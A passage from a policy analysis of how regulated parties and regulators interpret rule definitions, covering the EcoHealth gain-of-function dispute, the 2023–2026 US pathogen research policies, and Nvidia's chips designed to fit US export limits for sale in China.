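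Ebright also objected to the growth limit. The pause allowed no margin for expected enhancement, yet NIAID let growth increase up to tenfold before work had to stop. In an article by Kerr (2021), he said that NIH had "in effect, delegated to EcoHealth Alliance the authority" to classify its own research. That is a slight overstatement, because NIAID had asked other grant holders for the same kind of self-assessment since 2014 and made the final decision here too. But the emails show that NIAID's scientists relied heavily on Daszak's account, and none of them seems to have checked it against the published research.

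The pause did not specify which virus a hybrid should be compared with, so officials could use either of two comparisons. In its first letter, NIAID asked how the hybrids compared with natural SARS and MERS viruses, which are among the worst coronaviruses known. By that measure, a hybrid could be far more harmful than WIV1 and still not count as enhanced. The growth condition instead compared each hybrid with its own parent, which is the more natural reading of "enhanced".

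The critics have the better argument about which viruses the pause covered, because excluding SARS-like hybrids would have defeated much of its purpose. The case is closer on what officials should have anticipated. The study that Daszak relied on supported his claim, but only indirectly, because it had tested a different combination of viruses. In October 2021, Kim reported in *What's going on with EcoHealth Alliance, the NIH and coronavirus research?* that the outside scientists PolitiFact consulted were split on whether the experiment was high-risk gain-of-function research.

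None of this shows whether Daszak believed what he told NIAID, though some evidence from before the dispute counts against him. In his letter, he cited the Baric study that found WIV1 might infect people, but did not mention that finding. In 2015 he had told *Nature* that Baric's findings made another bat virus "a clear and present danger", and one of the hybrids carried a gene from that virus. He did not mention this to NIAID either.

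The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a bat virus can be dangerous even if a hybrid is no worse. But Daszak left out facts that NIAID needed to decide what to anticipate. He did disclose that the hybrids existed and which studies he was relying on, and the committee could have looked those studies up. No released email shows Daszak or an official privately accepting that the pause applied. "Technically not covered" suggests that Lambert knew the case was close, not that Lambert knew it was covered. The evidence supports calling this a disputed reading, aided by selective disclosure and weak checking, but does not establish deliberate evasion.

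### Fauci and Paul

The argument reached a wide audience on 11 May 2021, when Senator Rand Paul questioned Fauci, then NIAID's director, at a Senate hearing. Fauci said NIH "has not ever and does not now fund gain-of-function research" at the Wuhan institute, and repeated the denial twice.

Ten days later, in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, NIH (2021) said more carefully that it had never approved a grant for gain-of-function research on coronaviruses "that would have increased their transmissibility or lethality for humans". That wording is narrower than both the ordinary meaning of the term and the scope of the pause, which applied to mammals in general. In another letter to Grassley, NIH described the research covered by the pause as "a form of" gain-of-function research, which implies that there are other forms.

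Fauci stood by his answer when House investigators interviewed him in January 2024. He said he had meant gain-of-function research as the P3CO framework defined it, and that Paul "was thinking of a different thing". He had a respectable reason to prefer the regulatory meaning, since the government had spent three years working out a precise definition to end this sort of confusion.

His explanation has two weaknesses. He was speaking to the public, and anyone who looked up the term on NIH's website would have found the broad definition. His claim "has not ever" also covered 2016, when the P3CO framework did not exist and the much wider pause was in force. Fauci told the investigators that a similar analysis would apply to the pause, but whether it would is the point in dispute.

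The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic concluded that Fauci's testimony was "at a minimum, misleading". That fairly describes its effect on listeners, but it doesn't show that he lied, since he may well have had the narrower definition in mind throughout. The subcommittee's headline finding could also mislead. The subcommittee found that EcoHealth had used taxpayers' money for gain-of-function research in Wuhan, contrary to Fauci's statements, but it used the broad definition. A reader could easily take the finding to mean that the research broke the pause or should have gone to P3CO review, and research can meet the broad definition without either being true.

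NIH later replaced the web page. A version last updated on 12 July 2021 still carried the broad definition, but investigators interviewing a NIAID official in December 2023 noted that a new version had since appeared. The edit could not have moved the grant outside a rule, because the page had never imposed duties on anyone and the experiments were over by the time it changed. Critics still have reason to be suspicious, because the old wording supported their side of the argument. The edit may have been an attempt to win that argument or to clear up a confusing term.

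Paul continued to pursue the matter after he became chair of the Senate homeland security committee. Fauci appeared before it on 29 July 2026 and declined more than 100 times to answer, citing his right not to incriminate himself (Greene, 2026, *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress*). Paul argued that a pardon from President Biden had removed that right by protecting Fauci from prosecution over his past actions. But the pardon would not have covered false statements at the new hearing, and Fauci's lawyer said the right still applied. AP's *Senate committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt* (2026) reports that the committee voted 8–7 along party lines on 6 August to hold him in contempt, which set up a referral to the Justice Department. The hearing added little to the evidence on what the pause covered.

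### The audit and the penalties

The inspector general's January 2023 audit covered three NIH grants to EcoHealth worth about $8 million. The auditors declined to judge whether any of the research was gain-of-function or should have gone to P3CO review, which they considered a scientific question beyond their expertise. They noted that under NIAID's procedure, staff were to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to send a project to its internal review committee, and they recommended that NIH check whether staff were doing so.

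The auditors criticised both NIH and EcoHealth. NIH had missed chances to learn what the research was producing, and it had terminated the grant in April 2020 without a valid legal ground or notice of a right to appeal. EcoHealth had charged $89,171 in costs that the rules did not allow, including staff bonuses and travel, and had not ensured access to the Wuhan institute's records. The auditors partly blamed the rules for foreign research, under which NIH monitors the organisation it pays directly and expects that organisation to monitor its partners abroad. This works only as long as the partners cooperate, and the Wuhan institute stopped cooperating after the Covid-19 outbreak.

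In May 2024 the subcommittee's majority staff reported that EcoHealth had broken the terms of its grant by failing to report the mouse experiment. They also found that Daszak, while negotiating to have the grant restored, had not told NIAID that the Wuhan institute held unanalysed samples and genetic sequences paid for by the United States. They urged HHS to debar EcoHealth and Daszak, which would bar them from federal funding. The Wuhan institute had already been debarred.

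HHS suspended the grant later in 2024 and debarred EcoHealth and Daszak in 2025 for at least five years, according to U.S. Right to Know. EcoHealth dismissed Daszak and has since dissolved. HHS suspended the grant because EcoHealth oversaw the work in Wuhan poorly and failed to stop and report when the hybrid proved more harmful, so it did not need to decide whether the pause or the P3CO framework had covered the research.

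Baric had made much the same point to the House investigators. When they suggested that the experiment would not have triggered P3CO because the virus was not a human one, he replied that this didn't matter, since the experiment had triggered the condition EcoHealth had agreed to follow. The growth limit was crude, but officials could enforce it without first agreeing on what gain-of-function research was. NIH learned of the result more than two years after the grant year in which the experiment took place, so the limit did not give officials an early warning.

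## The rewriting of the pathogen rules, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, the month of the inspector general's audit, the Government Accountability Office also criticised the P3CO framework. The office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS had no standard for deciding when research was "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Two officials could therefore follow the rule and still disagree about whether to refer the same proposal.

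NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, was more concerned with scope. In October 2022, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that a draft from the board would extend review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate, because Covid-19 had caused a global disaster despite a low fatality rate. In its final report in March 2023, the board recommended including pathogens likely to be only moderately transmissible or virulent. It also wanted HHS to drop the blanket exclusions for vaccine and surveillance work.

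### The 2024 policy and the order that displaced it

In May 2024, OSTP issued a single policy to replace both the dual-use policies and the P3CO framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes its two categories as dual-use research of concern and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The dual-use category still used a list of agents, but the list was much longer. The pandemic category depended on what an experiment would produce, and a virus likely to cause only moderate disease could now qualify. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review than before, but that the rules were narrower than a proposal from the previous year.

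Both camps mostly liked the new policy. Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had found the P3CO framework too permissive, gave it an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), though he was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, also welcomed the policy but thought its success would depend on how federal health officials interpreted it. Those officials worked for the agencies that funded the research, and those agencies still decided which projects needed the stricter review.

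The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order opens by accusing the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. It stopped federal funding for such research in "countries of concern" such as China and suspended it elsewhere until the new policy was ready.

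NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) reproduced the order's definition for grant holders. The order defined dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that could have "significant societal consequences" and that would "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes. These nearly matched the seven effects in the 2012 dual-use policy, but that policy applied them only to listed agents, and the order had no list.

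### The 2025 review of NIH's grants

On 18 June 2025, NIH gave grant holders 12 days to check their own projects and report any that met the definition. It would not consider requests for exceptions. The University of Minnesota told its researchers on its *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* page that the order was "fairly broad in its wording" and that they had no clear guidance on how to show that a project fell outside it.

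NIH suspended 40 projects in July, according to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025). Treatment Action Group (2025), a New York organisation that campaigns on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, put the number at more than 40, including at least 22 on tuberculosis. It also cited a letter to the White House in which Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Public accounts don't make clear how many of those awards NIH later suspended.

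NIH's leaders and scientists disagreed about the list. According to NIH's account, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIAID's staff identified the projects that might fall under the definition, then "inappropriately" judged for themselves which ones did and cut the list. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, described the same event as Memoli overruling agency experts to add nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they had considered safe.

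NIH defends the suspensions by saying that they were temporary and that a final decision on each project would come later, under the new policy. That is a reasonable way to run a precautionary pause. But in June NIH had told grant holders that it would suspend projects "meeting the definition", a much smaller group than projects that might meet it. Staff who removed projects they thought fell outside the definition were applying the test NIH had published.

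The tuberculosis grants show how broadly the wording could apply. NIH had flagged twelve of them under the outcome about making an agent resistant to treatment. Treatment Action Group replied that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to learn how the bacterium already resists drugs or evades the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken it. Read literally, the outcome could still cover some standard research on drug resistance. The main protection for such work was the requirement of "significant societal consequences", which NIH's notice did not explain.

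Critics of gain-of-function research were also unhappy with the list because it contained almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, told Britschgi that the program officers responsible for viruses had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their projects. He said dozens of ongoing projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition. Emily Kopp, a *Daily Caller* reporter, noted that the list also omitted Ralph Baric's experiments on MERS viruses.

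If Ebright is right about the program officers' motives, this was definitional gaming by the regulator's staff. The absence of virus projects is suspicious because worries about viruses had led to the order. But nobody has published a message or instruction showing why the projects were missing. The officers may have thought that the projects did not "seek or achieve" any of the outcomes, or that earlier reviews had already cleared them. The public evidence establishes only a disputed reading of one definition, which brought in tuberculosis research that many experts thought harmless and apparently missed the coronavirus work that critics feared most.

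OSTP missed its 2 September 2025 deadline. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist, reviewed drafts of the new policy as an NIH contractor until August. He told Britschgi that the arguments inside NIH had been about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

### The July 2026 definition

The replacement came ten and a half months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for DGOF research. To count as DGOF, research with a biological agent must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

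- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
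- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

Several changes from the 2025 order correct faults in it. The order covered research that would "seek or achieve" an outcome, so it might not have covered a scientist who expected a virus to become more dangerous, but did not want it to, until the experiment was over. The words "substantial risk" bring such work under the rules from the start. The drafters also added the word "negative" to the description of societal consequences, which matters because a successful vaccine has significant consequences too.

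The policy applies to almost any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, including crops, so the seven outcomes cover much of ordinary microbiology. The policy must therefore rely mainly on its condition about consequences to narrow its scope. It defines those consequences as an event with "substantially negative" effects on an area such as public health, agriculture, the economy or national security. This definition is nearly circular, but the examples clarify it. They include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity, both much less severe than a pandemic. Information that could do harm if it spread can also count.

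This definition settles some of the older disputes. A virus like the one that causes Covid-19 would clearly meet the condition about consequences, so nobody would need to decide whether it is "highly virulent". Nobody could escape the rule by calling a hybrid "SARS-like", because the definition doesn't name any viruses. Making H5N1 or Ebola virus spread through the air would be banned. Adapting MERS virus to mice changes which species the virus infects, so whether the rule covered that work would depend on what consequences reviewers thought possible. The explicit exclusions for vaccine and surveillance work are gone.

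### A ban that depends on classification

A category below the ban, called potential DGOF research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could also have significant negative societal consequences. The government can fund this work after a new review body has examined it. The two categories share the outcomes and the condition about consequences, but differ in how likely the outcome is and whether the researchers are seeking it.

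Suppose a scientist does not want a flu strain to become more transmissible, but experts give the experiment a 5% chance of making it so. Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. Five per cent probably meets that test, so the experiment is at least potential DGOF research. It is banned if 5% is also a "substantial risk", but the policy does not define that term.

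A project's classification matters more under the 2026 policy than under any earlier one. A project that met the definition could still receive an exemption under the 2014 pause, or approval from a panel under the P3CO framework. The 2026 policy has no such second stage for DGOF research. The review body exists to "ensure research does not meet the definition", so it can clear a project only by concluding that the project is not DGOF research, and can't approve a dangerous experiment on the grounds that it is worth doing.

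There is a good argument for a flat ban. Weighing benefits against risks gave funders and scientists, who tend to believe in the research they have chosen, a second chance to approve it, and a ban removes that chance. But under a ban, a project classified as DGOF is lost rather than delayed, so everybody involved has more reason to argue about the classification.

The definition still takes some account of benefits, through a footnote stating that some research will help to develop medical countermeasures and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm to society. Because the footnote is attached to the definition, officials could use it to conclude that a promising vaccine project is not DGOF research. Two equally dangerous experiments might then be classified differently because one is more likely to lead to a drug. Critics had objected to the P3CO exclusion for vaccine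 work on much the same ground, although the new wording at least calls for a comparison instead of granting an automatic exemption.

A project that goes to review needs a risk mitigation plan, including changes to the experiment that ensure no DGOF research will take place. This requirement is meant to make researchers redesign borderline work until it is safe, which would be a success for the rule. But the policy's definition of a mitigation plan excludes plans for allowing "DGOF or potential DGOF research", while elsewhere the policy permits potential DGOF research after review. The agencies will have to resolve this contradiction in their guidance.

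### Attestations, audits and penalties

A researcher applying for federal life sciences money must first decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to the answer in writing. The researcher's university or company must confirm that the attestation is correct, and its designated official certifies "under penalty of law" that the application is truthful. The funding agency then checks the attestations for any proposal it is considering funding and looks for cases the applicants missed.

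Research suspected of being potential DGOF research goes to a single review body for all federal agencies, made up of officials and outside experts. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, but the funding agencies set it up, and it only makes recommendations to them. Advocates of stricter rules prefer oversight outside the department that funds the research, but Britschgi notes that this would require an act of Congress. The review body must still publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year on its recommendations.

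Under P3CO, the department's reviewers saw only what an agency chose to refer. The new review body may also audit negative attestations, in which a researcher states that a project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research. Each year it can select up to 25% of them at random. At that rate, a researcher who filed one false attestation a year would have about a 58% chance of facing at least one audit within three years. But the policy sets no minimum, and at a rate of 5% the chance would fall to about 14%. Every federal life sciences proposal needs an attestation, so auditing even a small share could take up much of the body's time.

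A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, and private whistleblowers can sue on its behalf. A junior scientist who knows that an attestation is false may be more likely than a random audit to expose it.

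These penalties work best against a plain lie. Someone who deliberately understates a risk can argue that experts disagree about what "substantial" means, and the False Claims Act requires the government to show that the person knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The policy also allows penalties for failing to "recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research", so an honest researcher can be penalized for misjudging a borderline case. It may be safest for that researcher to avoid the experiment.

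The rules on unexpected results are much stricter than those in the EcoHealth grant. A researcher whose work may have become DGOF research must halt it at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours, a deadline that EcoHealth never had. But the duty to stop now depends on the contested definition of DGOF research, unless the agency also writes a measurable limit into a grant's terms, such as the tenfold growth that triggered EcoHealth's duty to stop.

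### What the ban does not cover

The ban does not cover purely computational research, even when it is used to design a new biological agent, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy does apply if a proposal includes making the agent in a laboratory. OSTP is to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI, but according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

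The exclusion makes sense if the main fear is an accident, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. It makes less sense if the fear is misuse, because the drafters treated harmful information as a possible consequence of research, and a working design for a dangerous virus is that kind of information. They already knew about the issue, because NSABB, while preparing its 2023 report, had discussed software that could be used to find ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

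Privately funded research is also outside the ban. An institution that takes any federal life sciences money must check all its research against the definitions and report privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF work once a year, but it may continue that work. Companies and institutes that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures and warned that ignoring them could count against a later application. The drafters acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all DGOF research would require legislation. A president can attach conditions to federal grants but cannot use them to ban work the government does not fund, so this gap reflects the limits of presidential power more than a choice to spare companies.

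The rules for research abroad depend less on forecasts. The policy bars federal funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern. If China counts as one, this would have ruled out the Wuhan part of EcoHealth's grant, however its hybrid viruses were classified. It would also rule out harmless work there, including surveillance that might give early warning of an outbreak.

### The microbiologists' objection

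The American Society for Microbiology objected within days that the policy broadly defines several kinds of research the country needs to deal with infectious diseases. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, saw the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American standards, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. But he would rather the government spent money on safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting research "to detect, prevent, and treat illness".

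ASM represents many of the people whose grants are at stake, so its objection is unsurprising, but some supporters of tighter rules share part of its concern. Lipsitch, who is now at Stanford, said that the ways officials might implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. This criticism is more serious than a complaint about strictness, because it means that even a specialist who wants the policy to work cannot tell from the text what it will stop.

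ASPR, HHS's preparedness agency, replies in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy turns "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". It adds that the government does not intend to impede basic or applied research, and that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against bioterrorism. The purpose is to stop funding only the research with the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits".

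The government is right that one policy has replaced several, and that a list of agents would have missed the next new virus. Its claim that the policy is clear is much weaker. Whether a project is permitted or banned depends on "substantial risk", which nobody has defined, and on a judgement about consequences that experts could make very differently. The assurance about medical products does not help scientists whose work is several steps away from a product, as most basic research on tuberculosis is.

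Evidence also supports the fear that vague wording will stop useful work. In 2014 many researchers stopped work because they didn't know whether the funding pause covered them, and in 2025 NIH suspended at least 22 tuberculosis awards under a very similar set of outcomes. The 2026 policy may not have the same effect, because it comes with a review body that can clear projects and a promise of guidance. The objection will be much weaker if the guidance includes worked examples and a rough threshold for how likely an outcome must be to count as a substantial risk.

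### Deadlines and the continuing pause

The policy counted its deadlines from 20 July 2026. It gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to establish the review body, and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance and the list of foreign entities of concern. It gave research institutions 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to set up their own review committees and name a responsible official, and gave agencies the same time to put the new terms into grants. The policy is inconsistent about the guidance deadline, which is 180 days in the opening section and 120 days later on. NIH's notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the 120-day deadline.

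In early September, NIH's policy page listed no guidance for carrying out the policy. As of early December, there is no clear public confirmation that agencies met either the October or November deadline, though they may have done so with little publicity. The 180-day deadline has not yet arrived.

Any delay matters most to the scientists whose projects NIH suspended in 2025. NIH has said those projects will stay paused until its own requirements are in place, and the executive order's suspension lasts until both the guidance and the review body exist. Until then, researchers who think NIH misclassified their work have no review body to decide whether they are right.

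## Chips designed to fit US export limits

US limits on selling AI chips to China are numerical, so anyone can check a chip's data sheet against them, whereas the pathogen policies relied on forecasts. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, built the A800, H800 and H20 to fit these limits and sold them in China. These chips are the clearest public example in AI policy of products designed to stay within a numerical limit.

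### Two limits joined by "and"

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China its A100 chip or the newer and faster H100. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. On 7 October the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), turned this into a general rule. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

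- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- Its performance score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

The Bureau would normally refuse a licence to export to China. It scored chips by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation, because a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and both give a score of 4,992 (312 × 16 or 624 × 8).

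The A100 was therefore 4% over the performance limit and exactly at the limit for data transfer. The table compares the A100 and H100 with the versions Nvidia made for China, using Nvidia's published specifications for the fastest model of each chip.

| Chip | Performance score | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed for China under the October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
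| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

Nvidia confirmed the A800 in November 2022, a month after the US export rule, and the H800 the following March. For AI work, the main change in each was a slower chip-to-chip link. This exempted them because the rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions. The P3CO framework also required both of its criteria to be met.

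The US limited the speed of the links between chips because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips waiting for each other. But the handicap turned out to be modest. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, and the model was competitive with leading American ones when it came out in December 2024.

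### The 2023 revision

The Bureau had reached a similar conclusion by October 2023. In its revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that it had learned of chips outside the limits that offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the condition about transfer rates and kept the figure of 4,800, now under the name "total processing performance" (TPP). The formula is:

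TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second. Chipmakers count each step as two operations, so the figure on the data sheet is normally twice the MacTOPS. A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed an export licence even if its links to other chips were slow, so the A800 and the H800 both needed one.

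If the rule had limited only each chip's performance, buyers could have replaced one powerful chip with several smaller ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. A small, fast chip has a high density. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The A100's density is about 6.0, so the Bureau seems to have based this threshold on that chip again. The Bureau's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, described the density threshold as "designed to preempt future workarounds".

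The Bureau also created a lower tier for data-centre chips that came close to the main limits. It covered chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. An exporter had to notify the Bureau before shipping one to China, and the Bureau had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.

The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but Nvidia disclosed that the government had applied the main limit to its products on 23 October, effective immediately. By then, slightly more than a year had passed since the first rule. The Bureau had spent part of that time working through 43 public comments and consulting its technical advisory committees. When commenters asked for longer notice of new rules, the Bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. By the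 same reasoning, the gap between the two rules was harmful, because it gave those buyers about a year to stockpile the A800 and H800.

### The H20

Nvidia had its next designs ready within weeks of the stricter rules. TweakTown reports that Nvidia redesigned three chips, the H20, L20 and L2, to comply, and planned to launch the H20 on 16 November 2023 but delayed it. The H20 reached Chinese customers in 2024.

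According to its published specifications, the H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which the lower tier began for a chip of its density. Its processing silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, like the H100's, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is below the other lower-tier limit of 3.2. Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without obtaining a licence or notifying the Bureau.

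The H20 fits the 2023 limits so closely that the match is clearly deliberate, but Nvidia gave up much more performance to achieve it than it had with the H800. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing performance, so a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100 on work limited by processing speed. The Bureau had written the limits mainly to restrict the training of advanced AI models, and they served that purpose fairly well.

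The export limits did not cover memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read 4 terabytes per second from it, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. Nvidia also restored the full transfer rate between chips, 900 gigabytes per second, since the rule no longer limited it. These properties matter most when people use a model after training. To produce each piece of text, the chip has to read much of the model from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. On a task limited only by memory speed, the H20 would be about 19% faster than the H100.

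Fast memory became more important from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning also requires a model to produce huge numbers of practice answers, so fast memory now helps with part of training too. The gap in the 2023 limits therefore grew as AI methods changed, and Nvidia's product, whether by chance or by design, performed very well on what the limits did not cover.

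### Compliance or evasion

Nvidia maintains that a chip within the published limits is lawful. When it confirmed the A800, it said the chip met the government's clear test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second point mattered because the 2022 rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the restricted transfer rate. TechPowerUp reports that after talks with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in 2023, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reaffirmed that the company would follow the rules.

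This is a strong argument. A published limit defines what companies may sell as well as what they may not, and the Bureau had said it did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade. Nvidia did not hide the chips or misstate their performance. If the government wanted to stop Chinese developers from buying anything useful for AI, it could have set a much lower limit and accepted the lost sales.

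In December 2023, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo singled out Nvidia, warning that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day", according to Fortune (2023). She accepted that export controls had traditionally worked by companies designing just below the limit, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control*. But she wanted government engineers to tell companies which abilities the government meant to deny China, and she wanted companies to respect that intent.

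Raimondo's proposal would have replaced a numerical rule with something closer to a standard. Companies would have less reason to design chips to a limit, since they could lose their market as soon as the product appeared. Planning in good faith would also be harder, because chips are expensive to develop and Nvidia would have to guess how officials would judge each one. The threat also depended on officials acting quickly, but Raimondo complained at the same event that her department's export control work was underfunded, and the H20 was still outside the controls when she left office in January 2025.

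Nvidia broke no rule with either generation of chips, but selling the H800 was reclassification, even though the government's published limit gave Nvidia an incentive to do it. The chip had a new name and a slower link, but it kept the H100's processing performance and much of its value for training, which the government was trying to restrict. The H20 is closer to compliance, because Nvidia removed most of the capability that the 2023 limits measured and the government later objected largely to capabilities outside those limits.

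### Licences for the H20 and H200

On 9 April 2025, nearly 18 months after the Bureau released its revised limits, the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was acting because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement covered the properties missing from the published limits, but the government imposed it through a notice to one company instead of a general published limit.

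Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). This is a fair measure of what a company can lose when it designs a chip to fit a limit and the government then changes the limit. Huang has also long argued that the controls encourage Chinese companies to develop alternatives and shut American companies out of the market, but this is an argument against having the controls at all and has little bearing on how to define them.

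In July, about three months after the requirement took effect, the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, Fortune (2025) reports. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government a 15% share, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. Another Fortune article (2025) reports that Nvidia estimated that month that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. By late October it had earned only about $50 million from H20 sales under licence.

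In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 6.7 times the H20's, and better memory than the H100. In January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and began judging applications case by case. Its conditions include independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China relative to American sales.

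The new policy is better designed than the 2023 limits in one respect, because it takes memory speed into account. It is also far more permissive, since its TPP ceiling is more than four times the level that triggered a licence in 2022. A payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to a foreign military. The change is best understood as an open government decision to accept more risk in return for other benefits. The government is entitled to make that decision, and no company had to reinterpret a definition to bring it about.

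When approval depends on individual licences, how officials handle applications can matter as much as the limits. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official overseeing the Bureau, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. The effect on sales is still uncertain. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China in its August and November 2026 forecasts, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

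### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on them in a data centre abroad. The Bureau knew by October 2023 that Chinese companies were using foreign data centres. It responded by requiring licences for restricted chips sold anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. This did not stop those companies from renting chips, and the Bureau asked for public comments on that problem. A January 2025 rule would have limited chip exports to most countries, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

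The Bureau acted on chip rental on 16 November 2026, just over three years after it first raised the problem. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes an interim final rule that greatly increases scrutiny of chip sales to third-party data centres. The rule requires licences for five more countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, lists them as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, and says the rule aims to prevent Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely.

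Reports differ on when the rule takes effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the date as 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay. If the 90-day delay is correct, Chinese companies can keep renting chips under the old rules until February 2027.

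## The definition of a frontier model in US law

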